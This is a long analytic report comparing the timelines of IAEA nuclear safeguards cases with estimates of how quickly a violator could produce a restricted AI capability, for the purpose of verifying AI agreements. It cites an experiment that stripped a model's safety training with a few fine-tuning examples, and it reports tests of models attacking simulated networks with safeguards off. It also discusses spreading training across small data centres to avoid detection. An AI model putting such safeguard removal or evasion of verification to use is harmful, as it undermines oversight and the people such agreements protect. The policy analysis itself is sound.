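Iran had not changed its position by November 2026. It told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was publicly threatening further attacks, according to Newsday. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. But it promised to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association.

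Iran's officials go further and deny any breach. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei as saying that the alleged non-compliance stems from the American and Israeli attacks. But the Board made its finding the day before the first attack, over questions Iran had left unanswered since 2019. The attacks can explain only what Iran has withheld since they began.

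### The Western states' case

Britain, France, Germany and the United States call Iran's conduct "stonewalling". They told the Board on 19 November 2026 that the loss of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium should worry every member, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle currently keeps inspectors from the bombed sites. Grossi told the same meeting that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at Bushehr.

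The four governments argue that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Speaking for them that September, Farrey (2026) accepted in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said that the agency was ready to return at short notice and that Iran had not even told it where the Isfahan plant was. In June the UK government, also speaking for all four, had argued that Iran could host inspectors whenever it saw an advantage in doing so. It could cite Bushehr, where Iran had received inspectors during a war.

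The four governments also make a good point that Iran could write the report it owes the IAEA on the bombed sites and the uranium without sending anyone into a contaminated tunnel. Safety therefore does not excuse the missing report. Only the fear of revealing targets could, and Iran might address that fear by reporting the amounts first and the locations later. The IAEA has encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" of its own choosing.

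One of the four Western governments has been bombing the country it wants inspectors to enter, which weakens their case. In their statements of June and September 2026, the four governments mention safety concerns and "affected" facilities without saying who attacked them. Najafi stressed this at the November meeting, arguing that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

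Iran's argument is strongest for the weeks of fighting and for visits to damaged tunnels. It is much weaker for the autumn of 2025, when inspectors were working safely elsewhere in the country and Iran still sent no report on the uranium. The Western governments are probably right about the legal duty, but they have not assured Iran that inspections won't help someone plan the next attack. Until one side gives way, the IAEA has only its estimate of the uranium stock as of 13 June 2025.

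## Why some investigations take years and others months

Defenders of the IAEA can object that comparing these investigations with the detection goals is unfair. The goals apply to routine checks of declared material, whereas most of the long investigations concerned undeclared material or work that had ended years before.

The history of the goals supports this objection. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, explain that the agency turned "timely detection" into the practical task of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of safeguarded material from a particular plant. The agency built its standard list of checks around that task, so no goal covered a reactor that Syria had never declared.

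This is a defense against the charge that the IAEA breaks its own rules, but it doesn't make the delays less dangerous. A state can build a bomb from either declared or undeclared material, and its neighbors need a warning in both cases.

The objection also fails for Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium, because the monthly goal covered it. Inspectors missed the first checks because of war, but the goal still applied.

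### Two faster cases

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months. It took more than six years, so the IAEA was already suspicious when North Korea submitted its first declaration on 4 May 1992. Inspectors arrived on 25 May. When the agency analyzed North Korea's declared plutonium, the dates did not match the official account and indicated at least one earlier, undeclared round of reprocessing.

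In September North Korea kept inspectors out of some buildings at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, spent the autumn trying to persuade it to let them in. In December he asked for "visits" to two suspected waste stores, to avoid the more provocative term "special inspection". In February 1993 he asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused.

On 22 February Blix took the matter to a closed meeting of the Board, which saw American satellite images of a trench running from a laboratory to an underground waste tank. This was the first time the Board had seen US intelligence, according to *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015). North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Later that month the Board declared access to the sites "essential and urgent", and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would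 leave the NPT. On 1 April, just over ten months after the first inspection, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions.

The dispute continued for years after this quick finding. China opposed strong measures, so in May 1993 the Security Council merely called on North Korea to comply. The IAEA held technical talks with North Korea until November 2001 without settling the original questions. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

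Libya's case began on 19 December 2003, when its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he was giving up his programs for weapons of mass destruction. The next day Libyan officials admitted to the IAEA that they had been working on uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained documents on weapon design. Inspectors visited in late December and again in January. The Director General reported on 20 February 2004 that Libya had long been in breach of its agreement. On 10 March, 82 days after the announcement, the Board found Libya in non-compliance.

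Counting from Libya's announcement makes the system look faster than it was, because the IAEA had missed the program for over ten years. Before the announcement, British and American specialists had also visited more than ten Libyan sites without telling the agency.

After the finding, the IAEA took another four and a half years to close the case, although Libya gave inspectors prompt access to whatever they asked to see. Much of the equipment had come through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, so the IAEA needed information from suppliers and middlemen in other countries. In September 2008 it still described some of Libya's statements only as "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning that it had too little information to confirm them but no credible information against them.

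### The cases side by side

| Case | First sign | Finding | Settled explanation | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | 1991 | Largely by 1998 | Ordered by the Security Council; none from December 1998 to November 2002 | Council ended the IAEA's mandate in June 2007 |
| Romania | April 1992 | 17 June 1992 | 17 June 1992 | Full, at Romania's request | Reported to the Council for information |
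| North Korea | May 1992 | 1 April 1993 | Never | Partly refused from September 1992 | Nuclear test in October 2006 |
| Iran: secret enrichment | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | Mostly by February 2008 | Late and incomplete | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| Libya | 19 December 2003 | 10 March 2004 | September 2008 | Full | Gave up its program |
| South Korea | August 2004 | None | 2007 | Full, after earlier refusals | No report to the Council |
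| Egypt | September 2004 | None | 2008, except for some uranium particles | Granted | No report to the Council |
| Syria | September 2007 | 9 June 2011 | September 2026 | One visit to the reactor site, then mostly refused until 2024 | File closed |
| Iran: uranium traces | September 2018 | 12 June 2025 | Open | Late and incomplete | Reported to the Council in September 2026 |
| Iran: declared highly enriched uranium | June 2025 | No separate finding | Open | None to the stock | Reported to the Council with the uranium traces |

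The smaller cases involved tiny amounts of nuclear material. Romania's new government discovered that its communist predecessor had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and invited the IAEA to inspect. South Korean scientists enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. IAEA staff noticed in scientific publications that Egypt had worked with undeclared nuclear material.

The cases in the table reached the Board because they were serious or hard to settle, so they show how long disputes last, not how long inspectors usually need. By 2015 the Secretariat had reported only eight states to the Board for violating their agreements, although well over a hundred had such agreements. Findlay quotes David Fischer and Paul Szasz, two experts on the agency, on an informal understanding that inspectors can settle trivial deviations without the Board if nothing suggests a scheme to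 divert material. Most anomalies probably end this way, but nobody publishes a count. The IAEA restricts the circulation of its yearly safeguards report, which seldom names the states involved in lesser problems.

### Assessment, finding and full resolution

The length of a case depends on where one stops counting. The IAEA reaches a confident assessment when it can tell the Board, with evidence, what it thinks the state has done. The Board's finding may follow within days or years, and a settled explanation may take far longer:

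| Case | First sign to confident assessment | Assessment to finding | Finding to settled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 7 weeks | 1 day | Settled the same day |
| Libya | 2 months | 3 weeks | 4½ years |
| North Korea | 9 months | 5 weeks | Never settled |
| Iran: secret enrichment | 15 months | 22 months | 2 years 5 months for most questions |
| Syria | 3 years 8½ months | 16 days | 15 years 3 months |
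| Iran: uranium traces | 6 years 8 months | 12 days | Open after almost 18 months |

In five of these six cases, the Board voted within about five weeks of the assessment. The longest delays came before the assessment or after the finding.

### Five explanations for the delays

If refused access causes the delays, a case should stay open while the state keeps inspectors out and end soon after it lets them in. The times to full resolution fit this well. Romania's case ended in seven weeks after it gave inspectors full access, while North Korea never did so and its case never ended. Syria's case ended within two months of its letter declaring the uranium.

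However, refused access doesn't explain how long a finding takes. North Korea refused more than Libya or Romania did, yet the Board made its finding in ten months, partly because of the refusal. Goldschmidt, the former head of safeguards, argues in *Safeguards Noncompliance* that refusing access the IAEA has a legal right to demand is itself non-compliance if the refusal lasts more than a few days without a genuine safety reason.

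The IAEA has not always acted quickly when a state refused an inspection. When Syria refused an inspection of its declared research reactor in early 2010, the agency's legal adviser told Board members that a flat refusal would "not be consistent with safeguards obligations", but added that talks on a new date were under way. Olli Heinonen, then in charge of safeguards, complained privately that Syria had handed the agency a "golden ticket". The Board made no finding for another 16 months.

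One possible reason some investigations take years is that the technical questions are hard. If so, complicated cases should take a long time even when the state cooperates. Libya cooperated, and its case still took four and a half years, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to trace a large secret program with foreign suppliers. Old events are also hard to reconstruct. Some of Egypt's undeclared work had taken place 15 to 40 years earlier, and in 2010 the IAEA still could not explain particles of highly enriched uranium found there. But technical work can explain only a small part of the 19 years that Syria's case took.

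**A high standard of proof** could explain the Board's timing in Libya and Romania, but not in the other cases. It would lead the Board to act quickly when a state confesses and slowly when a state denies everything. Libya and Romania confessed and got quick findings. But North Korea denied the evidence and still got a finding within a year. Iran had admitted many of its failures by November 2003, but the Board took another 22 months to make a finding. South Korea and Egypt acknowledged undeclared work, and the Board made no finding.

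The formal standard of evidence is not very high. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement doesn't require proof of diversion, and Peter Jenkins, a former British member of the Board, says the Board has been "content with evidence, or even just grounds for suspicion". The Secretariat has a reason to set itself a higher standard, because it would lose credibility if the Board rejected its accusation against a state. It is likely to want more evidence before it reports when it expects more opposition.

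If **political reluctance on the Board** prolongs investigations, we would expect long waits between the inspectors' assessment and the Board's finding, and gentler treatment for states with powerful friends. South Korea is the clearest example of gentler treatment. In November 2004 the US ambassador argued that its violations weren't worth reporting to the Security Council, and Goldschmidt believes that the decision not to report them was at least partly political. The South Korean government had also refused to let inspectors visit a laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003.

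The votes also suggest that agreement on the Board became harder to reach. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 to 2, Iran in 2005 by 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, and Syria by 17 to 6 with 11 abstentions. Hibbs argues that for three decades the two superpowers had kept their client states in line. In 2003 many developing countries formed a Vienna chapter of the Non-Aligned Movement, and many of its members came to distrust the Secretariat's judgment. The Board's quick finding on Libya came after that change, but Libya had already confessed and did not resist.

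The waits between assessment and finding fit this explanation less well, since only Iran's first case had a long one. But political reluctance can also cause delay before the Board votes. In 2010 Heinonen told American diplomats that he would need to see strong support for an ordinary inspection in Syria before he believed governments would back a special one. If the Secretariat holds back a request or report until it expects enough support, the Board will appear to act promptly. The dates alone therefore cannot show how much of Syria's delay before May 2011 was political.

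Politics can also delay the end of a case. By 1997 the IAEA saw no significant discrepancy between Iraq's latest nuclear declaration and the agency's own "technically coherent picture" of the program. The United States opposed any statement that came near to declaring the nuclear case closed, because other governments could have used it to argue for lifting sanctions.

If the Board delays because it wants to keep a state cooperating, it should hold back while the state is making concessions and act when they stop. Iran's first case closely fits this pattern. On 10 November 2003, the day the Director General issued his damning report, Iran told the IAEA that it would sign an additional protocol and suspend enrichment. Britain, France and Germany had already indicated that they would not seek a referral if Iran kept its promises. Goldschmidt regards this as the main reason the Board did not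 report Iran that month. The Board found Iran in non-compliance only after Iran broke its suspension in August 2005.

Libya's case shows that a finding doesn't have to end cooperation. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised it for correcting its breaches. In April 2004 the Council welcomed Libya's cooperation, and the United States lifted some sanctions. But Libya had already decided to give up its program. A government that is still undecided might react as North Korea did, by announcing its withdrawal from the treaty within weeks of a stern resolution.

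The cases suggest that access largely determines how long a full resolution takes, and that politics and the hope of cooperation have more influence on the finding. Ten investigations are too few to separate these causes properly. The causes also reinforce each other, because a state with supporters on the Board faces milder consequences for refusing access.

### What other governments needed before they acted

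Governments have rarely waited for a full explanation, and in these three cases they relied on their own confident assessments. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before the IAEA knew it existed. Britain and the United States were negotiating with Libya months before the agency heard of its program. In October 2002 the United States, Japan and South Korea concluded, without the IAEA's involvement, that North Korea's enrichment work broke its agreements.

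A government without its own intelligence depends much more on the IAEA's assessment. Collective action has also usually needed a finding. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, 15 months after the finding but more than a year before the agency settled most of its questions. A full explanation mattered more for ending a case, though even then governments could act before they had one, as the United States did with Libya. The 19 years of the Syria case are therefore a poor measure of how long governments had to wait before they could respond.

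Acting on a confident assessment is also risky, because the assessment may be wrong, as the American assessment of Iraq was. When the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, inspectors had been back in Iraq for only four months and had not reported any "material breach" to the Security Council. More time for inspections would have been valuable, even though Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years.

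### Goldschmidt's proposals

Goldschmidt thinks the weakest part of the system is governments' response rather than inspectors' work, and has proposed two ways to speed up that response. Under one, the Board would treat every special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General said otherwise, which would stop governments from arguing over whether "breach" means the same as "non-compliance". Findlay objects that the Director General could still say otherwise, and that being flexible has helped the agency deal with very different cases.

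The other proposal is more ambitious. The Security Council would agree on a standard sequence in advance, before anyone knew which state it would affect:

1. If a state in non-compliance did not cooperate adequately, the IAEA could ask for wider powers of access, and the Council would make them legally binding.
2. If the Director General could not report within 60 days that the state was fully honoring them, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and reprocessing.
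3. If the state still refused, the Council would call on all countries to suspend military cooperation with it.

If the Council had started this sequence on 10 November 2003, when the IAEA issued its report on Iran, it would have reached the second step in January 2004. It actually first demanded a suspension two and a half years later, in July 2006. Goldschmidt says that by the end of 2006 it was too late to stop Iran from ignoring such demands.

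The sequence directly addresses refused access and political delay, and agreement should be easier when no government is defending a particular ally. But it would have to start with a finding, so a divided Board could still delay it. Goldschmidt writes that the Council would adopt the later resolutions "automatically", but he doesn't explain what would stop a permanent member from vetoing one to protect an ally.

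## How quickly a restricted AI capability could be produced

A deadline like Goldschmidt's 60 days helps only if the violator needs longer than that. For nuclear material, the IAEA publishes estimates of the time needed. AI production time, the equivalent for a forbidden AI model, has no official estimates. The ranges below rest on test results, company statements and arithmetic:

| What the violator has at the start | AI production time | Basis of the range |
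|---|---|---|
| A finished model with the capability | Hours to days | Time to copy the weights and start the model |
| A finished model that needs further training | 3 days to 1 month | A run of 10^25 operations; one observed gap of a month |
| Chips in place but no model | 1–10 months | A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 or 10,000 chips |
| No data center yet | 5–22 months | Two construction projects begun in 2024, plus the same run |

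The times in the bottom two rows are fairly close to the IAEA's 3–12 months for natural and low enriched uranium. The top row has no nuclear equivalent, because even a state that starts with plutonium metal needs a week or more to shape it.

### What the ranges assume

Like the IAEA's conversion times, the AI ranges assume a well-prepared violator who already has a working training method, a team that can apply it, the data, enough electricity, and software that runs reliably on thousands of chips. They also assume that the first full run succeeds. They cover only the time until the model works, and any harmful use would come later.

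These ranges leave out the experiments developers run to find out which method to use, so they apply to a violator that repeats what somebody has already done. Those experiments can take more compute than the final run. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for later stages of training. Nobody can give a production time for a capability that no model has yet, because it would include the time needed to discover how to produce it.

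### From chips to a trained model

The length of a training run follows from four numbers:

training time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

Take a run of 10^26 operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose the developer uses 40 percent of their capacity. With 100,000 chips, the run takes

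10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 10,000 chips it takes about 290 days. Newer chips do more than twice as many operations per second, so they would more than halve both figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale compute use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months, and these results fit that definition.

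Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several modest data centers, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could carry out a large run together. Twenty of them would have 100,000 chips. If slow connections between the sites cut the share of the chips' capacity used from 40 to 20 percent, the run would take 58 days instead of 29. A violator might accept that delay to avoid a single conspicuous site.

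A state without a data center has to build one first. In 2024 xAI said it had built Colossus, a center in Memphis with 100,000 chips, in 122 days inside an existing factory. At Abilene, Texas, builders started on a new site in June 2024, and the first racks of chips for OpenAI arrived about a year later. Building and training would together take five months with xAI's construction time and 29 days of training, or nearly 22 months with Abilene's and 290 days. The upper figure is probably too low for many states, because the builders of both sites could buy chips openly, while a state under export controls might spend years collecting them.

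### Starting from a finished model

A violator that already holds a suitable model can skip nearly all of this. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. The violator then needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the original developer needed to train it. If the model has the forbidden capability but safeguards make it refuse to use that capability, the violator only has to remove the safeguards, and a developer can leave them off.

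A finished model can sometimes gain a capability without new training if it is given more compute to work on a problem for longer. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when given much more compute per task than their developers used in training. A model could therefore pass a safety test run with a small compute budget and still show a restricted capability with a large one. Its holder could then produce the capability in the time it takes to rent more chips.

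Many states could lawfully hold a finished model, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far these open models trail the best closed ones at hacking. In its 2025 tests the lag was 6 to 10 months, and AISI later found that it had narrowed. The technology news site The Decoder reports a lag of four months on some tasks and about seven months on a simulated attack on a company network. A state that wants the hacking ability the best closed models had last winter might only have to wait for a developer to publish an open model that matches it. But AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will catch up as quickly with the larger advances closed models made in the spring of 2026.

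A model that falls short of the capability needs further training. Suppose this takes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the full run. By the same formula, it would take about 3 days on 100,000 chips or 29 days on 10,000.

One case from 2026 suggests that a month can be enough for a real gain. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete a second network, Cooling Tower. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that about a month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The case gives only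 a rough check on the calculation, because the month is the time between published results, and Anthropic may have started the extra training before the first results appeared.

Larger gains have taken longer. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Three Anthropic models from June 2024 to February 2025, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so most of the improvement must have come from reinforcement learning. The improvement took eight months, but Anthropic was still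 working out its methods, and a violator who already knew them could probably move faster.

### The compute requirement keeps falling

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability number C for each model. They then related that number to F, the operations used in training:

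C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability grows with compute, and b is the quality of the training method. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, which were used because within each family the method stayed the same and only the amount of compute changed. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

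A sixfold gain would cut the 290-day run on 10,000 chips to about 48 days. If the trend held for two years, the effect would be much larger:

| Time from now | Operations for the same capability | Training time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 290 days | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 5,400 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 900 |

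The factor of six is very uncertain. The two older Llama families give factors of four and five, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, a result Ho and colleagues distrust but cannot explain. Their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. After one year, the run on 10,000 chips could therefore take anywhere from six days to the original 290.

The method could also underestimate or overestimate the compute a violator would need. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design change makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. A violator with few chips might therefore get less than the average gain. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn partly from the output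 of a stronger model. A violator that could collect such output from a permitted model might need less compute than they estimate.

Anthropic's figures also show that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心 reports that many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. With 10,000 of the chips assumed above, a developer could have trained any of the Claude models below 10^26 operations in under 290 days.

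Outsiders disagree about how significant this figure is. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, points out that it covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, released in June, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods available since then have tripled efficiency. If so, matching that model would still take about 10^26 operations, and matching its successors would take more. He is right about the wording, but even if his guesses are correct, the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by two-thirds within a year.

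### How fast capabilities moved in 2026

Production time matters more if forbidden capabilities become achievable sooner than negotiators expect. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which humans could solve every environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's own account, reports that the best AI models of the time scored below 1 percent.

In the eight months from March to November, the best score on the standard test setup rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the 79 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), but that result is not fairly comparable with the March score.

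The two results for GPT-6.2 Astra differ by almost 30 points, although the model's weights were presumably the same in both runs. A violator could therefore gain a good deal of capability just by building better software around a model it already had.

AISI's network tests are closer to a capability that governments might want to restrict. After Claude Mythos Preview completed the test network The Last Ones in April, AISI built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 12 runs out of 12.

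| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of the same model | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of the same model | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All completed runs |
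| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute. It also cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that the public version could break into a well-guarded company. Still, it shows that within eight months the best models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating a much harder one.

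Forecasters had not expected this speed. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the best models of the spring beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Broader measures also show a less dramatic acceleration. The research group Epoch AI examined four of them in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and found strong evidence of a speedup in three.

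### Why gaps between releases are not production times

A release date shows only when a company chose to offer a model to customers, so production times can't be inferred from these dates. In September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its capability index. In November its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while its best internal model had reached 186.3, according to 机器之心. Anyone who followed only the releases would have underestimated Anthropic's progress by at least two months.

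Companies also hold models back for safety reasons. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that OpenAI said in August it was delaying the release of Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing. The model therefore had the dangerous capability before its release. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The delay will probably lengthen the gap before its next major release, but the company could still train a model as fast as before.

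Release gaps can also make production look quicker than it is. If a company starts a new model every three months and each takes a year, its releases will come three months apart, but a violator starting from nothing would still need the full year. Most of the production times in the table therefore come from the formula or from building times. The one-month gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview has the same weakness as a release gap, so it serves only as a check.

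### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

A violator can make a second copy of a model by copying a file, whereas a second bomb requires another significant quantity of material, which also has to be converted. Production time therefore applies only to the first copy. After that, the number of available chips limits how many copies the violator can run. A state with chips but no model faces a wait of 1–10 months, but if it steals the weights of a suitable model, it moves to the top row of the table at once. Scher and Thiergart therefore count strong security around the weights as part of verifying an agreement.

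Estimates of AI production time would also need updating more often than the IAEA's conversion times, which stayed the same between 2001 and 2022 because the work of casting and machining plutonium had hardly changed. At a sixfold gain per year, an estimate of AI production time from a fixed stock of chips would be badly out of date within months.

Governments and developers also disagree on where the danger starts. California's and New York's laws on frontier models set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for 10^25, which would cut the time needed to reach the threshold on 10,000 chips from 290 days to 29. OpenAI instead uses capability, and rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. This is closer to the danger than a count of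 operations, but it is one company's standard, and testers have to judge what counts as "many" or "well-defended".

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set themselves common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan objected that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, though it was the weaker model. Kaplan also warned that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a better loss. This is a strong objection to relying on loss alone, though Pachocki had not proposed that.

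The dispute stems from the lack of a unit for AI capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures capability in equal steps of improvement, as degrees measure temperature. Existing measures can even show different rates of progress. The evaluation group METR found that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster than in 2022–2025, while the rise in capability scores had not sped up nearly as much.

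There can be no AI equivalent of the significant quantity without a unit. Negotiators could pick a number of operations anyway, just as the IAEA settled on 8 kg of plutonium despite its critics. But a fixed number of operations would produce more capable models as efficiency improved, whereas 8 kg of plutonium stays equally dangerous from year to year. If efficiency really improves sixfold a year, a run of 10^25 operations in 2026 produces a model that would have taken about 2 × 10^27 in 2023.

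## Would an AI agreement face the same gap? The argument and its objections

Set beside the nuclear record, these production times suggest that an AI agreement could fail because inspectors and governments were too slow. The argument runs as follows:

1. A limit on AI protects other states only if they answer a breach before the violator has the forbidden capability in use.
2. A prepared violator could get that far within weeks or months.
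3. Disputed evidence of a breach would take as long to settle as it did in the hard nuclear cases.
4. So other states would establish the breach too late to stop it.

The conclusion would hold even with a much weaker version of premise 3. The Board took just over ten months to make its finding against North Korea, its quickest against a state that denied the evidence. A violator with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in that time. Even if the Board had reached its finding on Syria four times faster, it would still have been too late to stop such a run.

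### Punishment after the fact

Premise 1 leaves out deterrence by later punishment. Delay alone does little to weaken that deterrence. If a government discounts future losses by 5 percent a year, a sanction that comes six years and eight months late, about as long as the Board spent on Iran's uranium traces, keeps 72 percent of its weight. Doubt about whether punishment will come at all matters far more. A government that sees a one-in-five chance of punishment will give the sanction a fifth of the weight it would give a certain one, and the Security Council's failure to punish Syria would encourage such doubt.

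A forbidden capability could also make its owner harder to punish. Other governments might hesitate to impose sanctions on a state whose models could break into their power grids, just as they hesitate with a state that has a finished bomb. Companies are in a weaker position. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine an AI developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), and having a better model doesn't exempt the developer. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for powerful states but too strong for companies that a regulator can reach.

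The premise also relies on "in use" being a single moment. A state with a new hacking model might need months to use it against many targets, and a finding halfway through could still limit the damage. The premise is most convincing where the first use does the harm, or where nobody can take the model back.

Whether anyone can take a trained model away from a state depends on where its weights are stored. If they are in one data center, other governments could press for its closure, but they could never be sure that the state had deleted every copy, because the file fits on a few drives. Controlling the chips needed to run a copy would partly make up for this.

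If the developer has published the weights, the model cannot be recalled. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions in one country are unlikely to contain a model that anyone can download. By 2025, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public AI models, and free software could run compressed versions on consumer hardware.

### Which starting points leave any time

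Premise 2 is true of only some violators. A violator that already has a finished model with the capability needs only hours or days, so no investigation could matter. Removing a model's safeguards can be just as quick. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Such changes need so little compute that they would not exceed a limit on training operations.

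At the other end, a state without a data center would need 5 to 22 months and would have to buy chips from very few suppliers. Each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Governments would probably see several signs of such a project before any training began.

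The speed of an investigation matters most for a violator that has the chips but not the model, since it would need between one and ten months to train one. The states best placed to cheat are in this position or a better one. Gomes reports estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. Companies in both countries have models close to the frontier, so either state could train a finished model further, which might take less than a month.

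### How quickly companies and governments handled the AI incidents of 2026

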